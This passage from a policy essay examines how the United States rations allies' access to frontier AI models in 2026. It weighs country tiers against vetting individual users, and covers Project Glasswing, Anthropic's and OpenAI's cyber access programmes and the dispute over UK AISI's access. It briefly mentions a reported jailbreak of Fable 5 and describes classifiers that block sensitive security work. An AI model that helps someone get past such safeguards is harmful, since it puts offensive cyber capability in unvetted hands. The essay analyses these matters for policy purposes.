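Customers also have less to challenge in court when the government makes a request instead of issuing an order. Because the June letter was a binding order from Commerce, Legion could ask a court to set it aside. A Canadian company left off OpenAI's list would first have to show that the government, not OpenAI, had made the decision.

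#### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 was supposed to turn such arrangements into a regular process. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the administration had still not published the resulting framework by 13 October. Conner treats the framework as a licensing system in practice, although the order describes it as voluntary.

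Because the framework was secret, it was unclear which models it covered, who had been allowed to read it, and whether a participating company was allowed to share a model with a foreign government. An allied ministry therefore could not find out in advance whether it would receive a model, or whom to ask if it did not. Countries in the middle group of the Diffusion Rule had disliked their terms but had been able to read them.

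Thomas and colleagues quote Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, who thought after the June events that a process for American models was emerging. He thought it was still unclear how the administration would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards. Even a strict review of American releases does not cover those models.

### The British testers

These informal controls affected Britain, a close US ally. Leading American companies have voluntarily let UK AISI, which Britain set up in 2023, test models before release. The institute was evaluating Anthropic's new models when the June directive cut off its access, according to The Next Web.

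The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) regained access in the summer, but on 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior administration official said the government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

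This argument for delay has some force, because a new model may find unrepaired flaws in American networks, and each additional organisation with early access adds some risk of a leak. The official also said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But Anthropic worked with the US government and UK AISI in the same weeks before the launch of Fable 5, so any earlier policy had not made the British testers wait until after release.

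Anthropic had already acted in line with the request. It did not give its Mythos 5.1 model to UK AISI, Britain's official testing body, and said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, publicly acknowledged that it lacked access. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to bring in more partners, including international ones, as quickly as possible.

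The British government lobbied privately for a change. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits the reversal to behind-the-scenes work by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. It is unclear whether US agencies still test each model first.

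Britain regained its access without adopting American views on regulation. President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. Narayan was due to argue in a speech on 12 October, the day after the report, that frontier companies could not be left to regulate themselves. He also planned stricter rules on how companies that run critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches.

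The dispute lasted less than three weeks from the first report to the reversal. Britain had a well-funded testing body that American companies already used and a minister who could press its case in Washington, but many allies have neither. Even for Britain, the reversal was a decision by officials, and no published rule would stop them from changing their minds again.

### Access in early December 2026

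Fable 5.2, Anthropic's current public model, is on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, subscribers can use it on five kinds of paid plan, from individual to enterprise. Developers can use it through Anthropic's platform or the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is also public.

No published US rule ranks countries for hosted access to either model. Since Lutnick withdrew the June letter, a bank in London or Warsaw has not needed an export licence to send prompts to Fable. An unpublished letter could change that for a particular company at any time, as one did on 12 June.

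Access to Mythos 5.2, the version with fewer safeguards, is narrower. In September Anthropic offered its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, only to US organisations while it sought to add foreign partners. It is unclear which foreign organisations, if any, have received Mythos 5.2. The October reversal restored access for British government testers but did not give British banks or hospitals the right to use the model on their own software.

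## The case for ranking allies by country

Within four days of the ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, leaders at the G7 summit in France were discussing a way round it. Three diplomats described a plan to give selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). G7 countries could then have used the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had imposed the ban, pitched the idea. Ten days later, he exempted only American organisations.

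The fullest arguments for ranking countries come from the 2025 debate over the AI Diffusion Rule. The officials who wrote the rule, several think-tank analysts and Anthropic made these arguments mainly to defend limits on chips and model weights, so not all of their reasoning applies to hosted models.

### Technology spreads from whoever holds it

The argument begins with the risk that technology sold to a trustworthy buyer ends up with someone else. In the podcast *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule*, Frazier, Heim and colleagues (2025) discuss how this happens with chips, through smuggling and remote rental.

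Model weights are easier to move than chips. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) told cloud providers to be wary of helping to train a controlled model for a company from outside the favoured group, because BIS saw a substantial risk that the weights, "due to their digital nature", would be transferred to a country for which a licence was required.

Ben Buchanan, a former White House AI adviser, defended the rule by arguing that the United States and its allies had an extraordinary advantage in computing power. "We should be careful where we send this," he said at a symposium covered in *'Nvidia has done just fine'* (Combs, 2025). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that he wanted the infrastructure for training frontier models to stay "in the United States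 and closely allied countries". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in the same announcement that the rule also took account of allies' wish to share in the benefits. These officials had already decided that some countries should have the technology, and they were trying to choose which ones could hold it safely.

### Allies do not all carry the same risk

A supplier worried about onward leaks will prefer buyers in countries that prevent them. BIS left Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland out of the top group although they had strongly supported US security policy, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that the United States also applied an unofficial test. It wanted partners whose re-export rules and enforcement matched its own, and it doubted that some dependable allies could police a sale after it had happened.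 A loyal government may still have too few inspectors to notice that a shell company is buying servers for someone else.

This is a reasonable test for chips, though nobody outside the government can check whether Poland failed it. Hosted models would need a test of whether the authorities can find out who is behind a suspicious account, and whether the counter-intelligence service can catch a spy inside a bank that has access. A country's record on smuggled servers is weak evidence of either ability.

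### Governments can bind other governments

Supporters of tiers want the US government to deal with foreign governments, which have powers over their own residents and can promise to use them. An American company cannot investigate hundreds of millions of users, and American police have no powers in Poland or Malaysia.

The Biden administration offered a modest version of this bargain. Under White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government earned the doubled chip cap by aligning its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with American efforts. Anthropic, in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), asked for firmer terms. It wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from US companies.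 Each would have to:

- align its export control system with the American one
- act against chip smuggling and against remote use of its computing power by China
- stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

The *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* from IAPS, another think tank, recommended that importing countries, "including allies", uphold US controls or face strict limits on what they could import.

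Tiers would also save officials work. According to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), four US departments can review a licence application, and each can vote to refuse it or add conditions. Without a general policy, sending thousands of requests through that process would be "a recipe for exporting nothing at all". Bargaining with every government separately is also slow. The Biden administration took months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and never reached a broader agreement with the United Arab Emirates. Under published tiers, most countries would get standard terms, and officials would negotiate only with those that wanted more.

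Heim, a researcher at RAND, adds in the podcast by Frazier and colleagues that before 2025 officials negotiated licence conditions in private, so nobody else knew what the officials had asked for. McNaughton, who worked on the BIS team that wrote the rule, warned in *AI National Security Policy* that replacing it with confidential agreements would create dangerous uncertainty for companies.

The unpublished orders and requests of 2026 have strengthened this part of the case, because with a published ranking, allies would at least have known where they stood. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, feared that Australia would face either a long queue or an opaque licensing system that could cut it off abruptly. Australia had already waited two months for Mythos Preview. The centre wants trusted allies to have priority access to the most powerful models, and notes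 reports that Britain was lobbying for a list of approved countries.

### A better tier as a reward

If better access is valuable, governments may tighten their own controls to get it. The 2025 rule made limited use of this incentive because it did not describe any way to join the favoured group. A country that did everything Washington asked would still have had less favourable terms.

Both the Carnegie Endowment and Anthropic wanted countries to be able to move up a tier. Anthropic proposed this for countries with secure data centres and strong technology controls. Carnegie's analysts would have told governments that they could move up but left the exact requirements vague, to preserve American bargaining power. That vagueness conflicts with the argument from transparency, because a finance ministry will hesitate to pay for new customs inspectors without knowing whether they will earn the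 country a better tier.

Both also wanted tighter limits on small purchases by the middle group. Anthropic calculated that the licence-free allowance of about 1,700 H100 chips was worth roughly $40 million per buyer, and said smugglers could split larger orders to stay under it. Carnegie suggested starting at around 300 chips. Their revised system would have been more generous to governments that cooperated and stricter with unknown buyers everywhere else.

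No one knows whether the reward would have worked. CSIS doubts that countries in the middle group would simply try to move up, since some might instead jointly build a cheaper, less advanced set of AI technologies that gave them enough independence. Open-weight models would make that easier. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) likewise acknowledges that allies will accept conditions only while American models are far enough ahead to be worth it and the terms are credible.

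### How the number of holders affects the risk of a leak

One argument for a short list of recipients is that each added organisation raises the chance of a leak. If each organisation with a model has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, and leaks are independent, the chance that 50 organisations all avoid a leak that year is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. That leaves a 39 per cent chance of at least one leak. These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of any real organisation's security. For *n* organisations with a yearly risk *p*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

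| Yearly risk for each organisation | Chance of at least one leak among 50 | Chance of at least one leak among 200 |
|---|---|---|
| **1 per cent** | 39 per cent | 87 per cent |
| **0.1 per cent** | 5 per cent | 18 per cent |

The two columns match the approximate size of Anthropic's Mythos programme in April and June 2026.

The table supports keeping the list short, but it gives stronger support to choosing members carefully. Two hundred organisations with good security are less likely to have a leak than 50 with poor security. In a group of 50 where 40 members each have a 0.1 per cent risk of leaking and ten each have a 1 per cent risk, the chance of at least one leak is about 13 per cent. Removing the ten weaker members cuts it to about 4 per cent. A country ranking would exclude those ten if they were concentrated in one or two countries. If they were scattered across every ally, it would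 shut out many careful organisations and keep some careless ones.

The assumption that leaks are independent is also wrong in practice. Organisations buy the same software and hire the same contractors, so one flaw can expose many of them. If each organisation's risk stays at 1 per cent but leaks tend to come together, the chance of at least one is below 39 per cent, but a bad year brings many more leaks. A determined intelligence service raises the chance because it can look for the weakest member and keep trying, so each new member gives it another target.

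The developer can also leak the model's weights. If its own risk of a leak were 10 per cent a year, sharing the weights with 50 organisations that each had a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent would raise the total only to about 14 per cent. Restricting allies' access makes little difference when the developer protects the weights poorly.

The calculation also counts all leaks as equally serious, which is a large simplification. A provider can close a stolen account but cannot recall stolen weights, so the numbers support limiting who holds weights much more strongly than limiting who can send prompts.

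### Weaker, later or more closely watched versions

Washington could rank allies by country and still give all of them access to a model, with some getting a less capable version. The Chicago Policy Review, a student-run policy journal, calls this "capability tiering" and expects it to emerge from the 2026 interventions. It compares the practice to arms exports, where the United States has sometimes kept its most advanced equipment for itself and sold allies a capable but more controlled alternative. Unlike a fighter aircraft, which stays largely the same after delivery, a hosted model can be changed by its provider at any time.

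AI companies already have the technical means to give some countries more access than others. Anthropic set different safeguards for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI gives different users different levels of access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. These companies vary access by customer and purpose, and a government could ask them to vary it by country as well.

| Lower tier | What it would protect against | What the ally would lose |
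|---|---|---|
| **Later release** | Attacks on American systems before their owners repair them | Time to repair its own systems |
| **Weaker abilities** | A spy using an ally's account to write attacks | The same abilities for its own defenders |
| **Closer monitoring** | Misuse and distillation that the provider would otherwise miss | Confidentiality, since the provider sees more of its work |
| **Easier withdrawal** | A risk that officials discover after release | Confidence to build services on the model |

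Closer monitoring probably burdens an ally least, because its security staff can use the full model from the first day. Giving allies a model with weaker abilities is harder to justify. Much of the world runs the same operating systems and browsers, so a Polish bank that finds and reports a flaw can protect an American bank too. The United States Studies Centre argues more broadly that frontier models help allies contribute to collective security.

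The Chicago Policy Review argues that Washington should settle the terms of access before improvised decisions become a hierarchy "that no ally helped design". Allies would need to know what determines their level of access, when officials may restrict it, and what protects them from suddenly losing it. In return, those with the best access would accept common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control who uses the models and limit onward transfers. The Review predicts that Australia, Britain, Japan and a few European countries will bargain for better models and shorter delays.

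### Why rank close allies if the worry is China?

Supporters reply that American technology often reaches China through other countries. Washington restricted chip sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly because of diversion, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment expected it to move again after the next round of controls, perhaps to India or Latin America. A rule that covered only China would miss each new route. Secrets have also leaked from close allies, including uranium centrifuge designs that reached Pakistan in the 1970s from a joint British, Dutch and West German programme.

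This justifies checks on transit countries, but it is little help in deciding whether Germany deserves better terms than Poland. In one smuggling case that Anthropic cited in 2025, Singaporean prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Singapore was in the middle group. In another, 53,000 banned chips went to China through a company in South Korea, which was in the favoured group. Those chips were worth $12 million, or about $226 each, so they were not the data-centre processors that the rule was mainly about. Neither case involved the countries whose exclusion caused the most offence in Europe.

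Carnegie's analysts preferred tiers to every alternative they considered, but they suggested adding the entire EU, Iceland, Israel and Switzerland to the favoured group, because these countries posed little smuggling risk and were important markets for American cloud companies. Nearly all NATO members would then have had the same terms. The strongest published defence of country tiers is therefore mostly a case for ranking allies above transit countries, with little ranking among the allies themselves.

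A finer ranking might still make sense for access to model weights or to models with few safeguards, where each additional holder adds more risk. Britain could argue for a place near the top because it has a government body that already tests unreleased models, and an ally without one could earn the same place by creating one.

For ordinary hosted access, ranking close allies could help China. The United States depends on Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and Carnegie warned that if Washington shut out close allies, both countries might stop cooperating or roll back their existing restrictions. Chinese chipmakers could then catch up much faster.

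## The case for vetting users instead of countries

Opponents of country tiers think nationality is the wrong test among allies, for two reasons. Chip and cloud companies, backed by some of President Trump's advisers, want to sell American technology as widely as possible. Many security specialists want the people who repair software to have the best models wherever they live. Both groups accept that some customers should be refused, and vetting is a way to identify them by examining each customer.

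### The commercial argument

In January 2025, Nvidia, whose chips the AI Diffusion Rule restricted, argued that the rule would control technology already found in gaming PCs, add nothing to US security and weaken American companies abroad. The company did not suggest a replacement.

In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a compromise in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. He wanted to keep the security standards for data centres and the strict duties on their operators, but drop the quantity caps and the second tier of countries. Smith had just announced a $700 million expansion of Microsoft's Polish data centres. He argued that customers in second-tier countries would turn from American suppliers to China if they doubted they could buy enough computing power later.

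Maccioni, Saba and colleagues reported from Riyadh in May 2025 that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said the policy of keeping advanced chips from hostile countries was never meant to cover friends and allies. A month later he told a conference that "diffusion, again, is how technology companies win", according to MeriTalk. He would consider it a victory if American technology made up 80 per cent of the world's computing power in five years. His colleague Sriram Krishnan also judged success in models and applications by market share, telling Axios in *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) that "the metric is market share".

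Market share is a poor guide to which customers a supplier should refuse. A Chinese company renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia adds to the American total by Sacks's measure, although BIS now requires a licence to supply large arrangements of that kind. Sacks accepted that chips should not reach adversaries, so he still needed a way to tell safe buyers from unsafe ones. Nvidia and Microsoft had sales at stake when they warned about China, and their warning is more persuasive for hosted models than for chips, because a customer can switch to a Chinese model much faster than it can replace a data centre.

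After the June 2026 ban, Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak and that he hoped the controls would end quickly, according to New Kerala's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix* (2026). In Nolan's interview *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (2026), Smith said that officials had been right to act on an urgent risk but that export control was their only tool. He said they had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable from everyone and turned to export law when it refused.

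If Smith is right, officials used nationality only as a legal means to an end, and the ban does not show that they thought Canadians riskier than Americans. But Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, which suggests some concern about foreigners was real. Either way, Smith thought American companies now had to convince foreign buyers of "certainty of supply, continuity of supply".

### The security experts' letter

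Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the open letter of 14 June 2026 to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. It had 126 signatures when SC Media reported on it, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of corporate security. The signatories included Joe Levy, chief executive of the British security company Sophos, and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency.

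The signatories called Anthropic's Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They argued that the reported jailbreak only let Fable 5 review code for security, and they agreed with Anthropic that other models could do the same. On this view, the ban took away defenders' best tool but did little to hinder attackers.

In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said the White House seemed to have been alarmed by Fable's ability to write a "proof of concept", which demonstrates that a flaw is real. Attackers can build on these demonstrations, but security teams also use them to work out how to protect systems. Stamos said only the Mythos models could turn them into complete, autonomous attacks.

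The letter does not settle whether nationality is a good test. The ban took the models from Americans too. Had it worked as written, it would have spared most American defenders but still cut off people such as Levy's British staff. The signatories asked for rules based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, with no more restriction than public safety required, but did not propose a vetting scheme.

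Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security company Embroidery, pointed out that most defenders would still lack access to Mythos if the ban were lifted, because Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing. Anyone who wants to base access on vetting instead of nationality has to show that vetting can admit more than a small group.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing members itself. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners, all American, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members could use it to search their own and open-source code for flaws and to test their defences, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the work.

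On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new members were based in more than 15 countries, and many ran power, water, healthcare or communications services. 9to5Mac, citing the Financial Times, reported that Samsung and NATO were among them. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting the model.

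#### What members found

The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month, according to Anthropic's May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

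Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious. About 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated.

Repairs were much slower. By 22 May, software maintainers had patched 75 of the about 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. It was still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

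These results strengthen the case for admitting foreign organisations. Mozilla's repairs protect everyone who installs the new Firefox, wherever they live, and companies repair their own code faster than volunteers repair open-source code. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning code, used a less capable public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A foreign bank with its own software and engineers could put a strong model to use immediately, without adding to the volunteers' backlog.

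### Vetting at a larger scale

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced security tools. It could not choose that many by hand. Its Cyber Verification Program lets applicants come forward instead, and since October 2026 it has had three levels. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

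| Level | Who may apply | What Anthropic asks for | What the model will help with | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defense Access** | Individuals and organisations | Proof of identity, a description of the work and, from organisations, basic login security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real | Two days |
| **Red Team Access** | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also evidence of testing experience, background checks and control over staff devices | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Two weeks |
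| **Specialized Access** | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems, and a review involving the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | None |

Anyone can use Anthropic's public models to review code and patch known flaws, but classifiers may block more sensitive security work. Members of the program face fewer of these blocks. Some uses, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference, remain forbidden at every level of access.

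Every access level now includes Mythos 5.2. Anthropic accepts passports and national identity cards, and its instructions don't list eligible countries. A British bank that could not get Mythos 5.1 in September can therefore apply for Mythos 5.2. Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already had.

#### Records and withdrawal

Monitoring depends on what data the provider keeps. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explains that the 30-day storage rule Anthropic set for its Mythos-class models in June covered even customers whose contracts promised no storage. Anthropic said it would log each time a person looked at the data. Customers objected, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company gave way within three months.

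Members of the Cyber Verification Program must still let Anthropic store their monitoring data unless it has exempted them. The company is also introducing a system that lets eligible customers keep this data in cloud storage they control. An allied ministry has good reason to want this, because its prompts could otherwise give an American company a list of unrepaired flaws in government systems. However, a provider that keeps less data will find it harder to investigate a member it suspects.

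Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Members can also lose access if they use the program to serve their own customers without separate approval.

#### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added higher levels for people willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. SecurityBrief US reports that the company bases access on the user's identity, how they use the model and any evidence that they can be trusted.

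OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* described three levels of access in June, and both individuals and organisations can apply. The ordinary GPT-5.5 had standard safeguards. Approved defenders got GPT-5.5 with fewer unnecessary refusals, for work such as analysing malware. A smaller group, subject to stronger checks, could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for authorised break-in tests. Buying a contract did not guarantee access, and approval did not exempt members from data storage.

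Only members' own staff may use the scheme, and only on systems they have permission to test. Members cannot resell it or build it into a product. OpenAI can suspend a member at its sole discretion without a refund, and a member that breaks the terms must cover any resulting claims against OpenAI. Government users have a separate version, limited to defensive work for an approved public mission.

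#### Giving users results instead of the model

A provider can also serve people it has not vetted closely by giving them only the model's finished work. Since August 2026, Claude Security has let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that users never instruct the model directly, so they cannot steer it towards writing an attack.

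An intruder could use a list of unrepaired flaws, so the provider has to make sure customers scan only code they own. If it does, a hospital in Portugal could use the model to repair its software without anyone deciding whether Portugal belongs in the top tier for access.

### Objections to vetting

European governments objected in the spring that an American company was making decisions about their security. Vetting users does not remove that objection. A government that loses access under a country ranking can complain to Washington, but a hospital that Anthropic rejects can do little except apply again after seven days. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body including public and private organisations might eventually run such work. That body could hear appeals, if allied governments had a say in it.

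The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access, the highest level of access, so a foreign power company that wants to test its own grid with the least restricted model still has to go through a process that involves Washington.

None of the 11 launch partners that Anthropic named was from a poorer country. The June expansion helped, but it chose organisations by how many people an attack would affect. This favours large suppliers, which are mostly in rich countries. The open application process is fairer, but its evidence requirements can also favour established firms. To qualify for Red Team Access, a testing company can show a recognised accreditation or credit for a recently discovered flaw. A company with neither needs at least two certified testers, a year's business registration, public information about its services and proof of recent work. A small company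 in Kenya could meet these conditions, at some expense.

Critics also say that the criteria are secret. That was largely true of Glasswing in April and is still true of the US government's "trusted partner" list. The newer schemes publish much more about their criteria, but OpenAI does not explain how it weighs the factors it considers, and Anthropic warns that meeting its listed conditions does not guarantee approval.

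Some published criteria for vetting users still take country into account. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons an organisation might not get access, including the legal environment where it operates, the risk that someone diverts the model's abilities, and the risk that someone compels the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, which could exclude many allied defence suppliers. Anthropic does not say how it rates particular countries, so an applicant cannot tell whether its government's laws counted against it.

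A vetted organisation can still have a spy on its staff or lose a password. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks will not prevent all misuse. Providers therefore also try to limit the damage. Anthropic, for example, restricts the number of users at the higher levels, makes login keys expire and can close an account. It can enforce some of its rules in its own software, but relies on the organisation's word for others, such as background checks. A government can check such promises more thoroughly, which is one reason to involve allied authorities in vetting.

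### Combining the two approaches

Governments can combine country and customer checks. The Diffusion Rule did so for chips by letting vetted operators exceed a country's cap. Microsoft's compromise would have removed the caps for allies but kept the checks on operators. For hosted models, a government could bar organisations from hostile countries, ask for more evidence where diversion is common, and otherwise judge each applicant on its own security.

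Allied governments could also improve the checks. Anthropic asks organisations for a business registration number, which is more useful if the national registry detects false ownership claims. A British or Polish agency could confirm who controls an applicant, so the American provider would not have to rely on documents it cannot easily verify.

The two approaches conflict when a customer with a good record is in a low-ranked country, or one with a poor record is in a high-ranked country. Suppose an Indian testing firm has accredited staff, strong login security and a history of reporting flaws responsibly, while a German company shares passwords and rarely updates its systems. A country ranking like the one in 2025 would favour the German company, while vetting would favour the Indian firm. If customers had to pass both tests, neither would get access. That is the safest option against leaks,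 but it leaves the Indian firm's clients with flaws that the firm could have found using the model.

Vetting a firm cannot remove the risk that its government will force it to hand over its access, because even an honest, well-run firm may have to obey. This is a good reason to keep considering a firm's country if that country is under Chinese or Russian influence, but not to rank Germany above Poland, since neither government is likely to seize a company's account for China.

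## What allied governments want

Allied governments want guaranteed access to American frontier models. That would mean known criteria for who qualifies, notice before anyone withdraws a model, and a say in the decisions. Many also want models and computing power of their own. Most pursue both aims, because an ally with a usable alternative can bargain harder over access.

### Objections to the 2025 country groups

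The European Commission, which runs trade policy for all 27 EU members, objected to the AI Diffusion Rule as soon as the Biden administration announced it in January 2025. In a joint statement, Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule would have split the EU's single market, in which goods move between members without customs barriers, by setting stricter terms for selling advanced AI chips in Poland than in Germany.

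Poland, Switzerland, Israel and other countries outside the favoured group also objected. Washington could have satisfied any one of them by moving it into that group, but promoting Poland alone would not have satisfied the Commission, because 16 other EU members would have remained in the middle group. The dispute lapsed in May 2025, when BIS announced it would not enforce the rule.

Ranking allied countries for access to hosted models would raise the same problem. If France ranked above Poland, a bank with offices in Paris and Warsaw might have to give its staff different models for the same work.

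### Reactions to the June 2026 ban

The ban of 12 June 2026 treated France and Germany no better than Poland. Euronews (2026) reports that Commission officials accepted that powerful AI justified some restrictions, but objected to restrictions that discriminated against trusted partners. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson for technology sovereignty, doubted that anyone could name "a more trusted partner than Europe". He was disputing where Washington had placed Europe, so his argument is compatible with sorting countries into tiers by trust, provided the whole EU is in the top tier.

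Britain reportedly lobbied for a list of approved countries but got no exemption before the ban ended. In early June, before the ban, the EU reached an agreement with Anthropic to give its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos 5, according to *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, an opinion article from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank. The Commerce Department's letter arrived within days, and Anthropic switched the model off. On 17 June the EU was still seeking access to Mythos to study it, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. A contract with an American company cannot protect an ally from a US order to that company, so guaranteed access also needs a commitment from Washington.

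### The G7 talks on trusted partners

Allies came closest to a joint exemption with the G7 plan for "trusted partners". Representatives of several countries discussed it with American officials, mainly Lutnick, around the opening dinner at Évian-les-Bains on 15 June. One diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies.

The choice between listing countries and listing companies would have greatly affected who got access. A list of countries could have restored Fable 5 to every user in Britain and Canada, vetted or not, while leaving out Australia and South Korea, which are not in the G7. A list of companies could have admitted a Polish power company while most British firms stayed cut off.

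On 17 June the G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (Rose, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to get frontier models shared. The companies could not have agreed to this on their own, because Anthropic was under a US order.

The G7 leaders ended the summit with a joint statement promising closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). The G7 has no formal powers, so the promise did not oblige Washington to give anyone access. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that Europe and the United States have a common interest in people and companies safely using the best models, because they use each other's technology and their financial systems are connected. The White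 House said only that it had "an open line of communication with our allies" and still meant to address its security concerns.

The talks do not appear to have produced a scheme, and the G7 governments seem to have announced no list of partners, criteria or start date. The "trusted partners" that Lutnick exempted from the ban on 26 June were all American. He withdrew the ban four days later, which gave the allies their access back without any guarantee of keeping it and removed the immediate reason for a deal.

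### A place in decisions

By the start of July the EU had sent a delegation to the United States to settle the scope and frequency of a technology dialogue. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the two sides expected to discuss frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. The EU ruled out negotiating over its legislation. This could cause problems, because the EU regulates AI developers more strictly than the United States does, and Washington could ask for looser rules in return for better access.

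Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in the process so that countries would apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". He was asking for more than advance notice, since a government can publish its criteria early and still write the rules alone. CEPA warns that under Lutnick's proposal, access could become a privilege that Washington can remove at will, and allies could end up competing for places on its list.

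The Commission is also trying to become a more useful partner. GMF reports that the Commission's July *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* aims to strengthen Europe's ability to evaluate models and to create structured ways of getting secure access to them. Britain's experience suggests that this could help, since its testing institute had something to offer American developers and regained early access in October. But the institute had lost that access at Washington's request, so skill in testing models does not guarantee access to them.

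NATO has not been a promising place to negotiate. Before its summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, an official told Politico that the closing statement would mention AI and cyber issues only briefly, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026). Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who formerly led NATO's cyber policy, said that allies avoid formally discussing subjects without consensus, and she expected them to talk informally at the summit instead. The State Department's cyber bureau did not plan to send anyone.

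The State Department nevertheless wanted every ally to adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities". Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, also wanted NATO to adapt, arguing that if allies moved first, they could use any capability available to their adversaries. An ally that follows this advice by adopting American models becomes more exposed to the next ban. Jeanne Shaheen, a US senator, planned to attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not alienate them over access.

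### Independence

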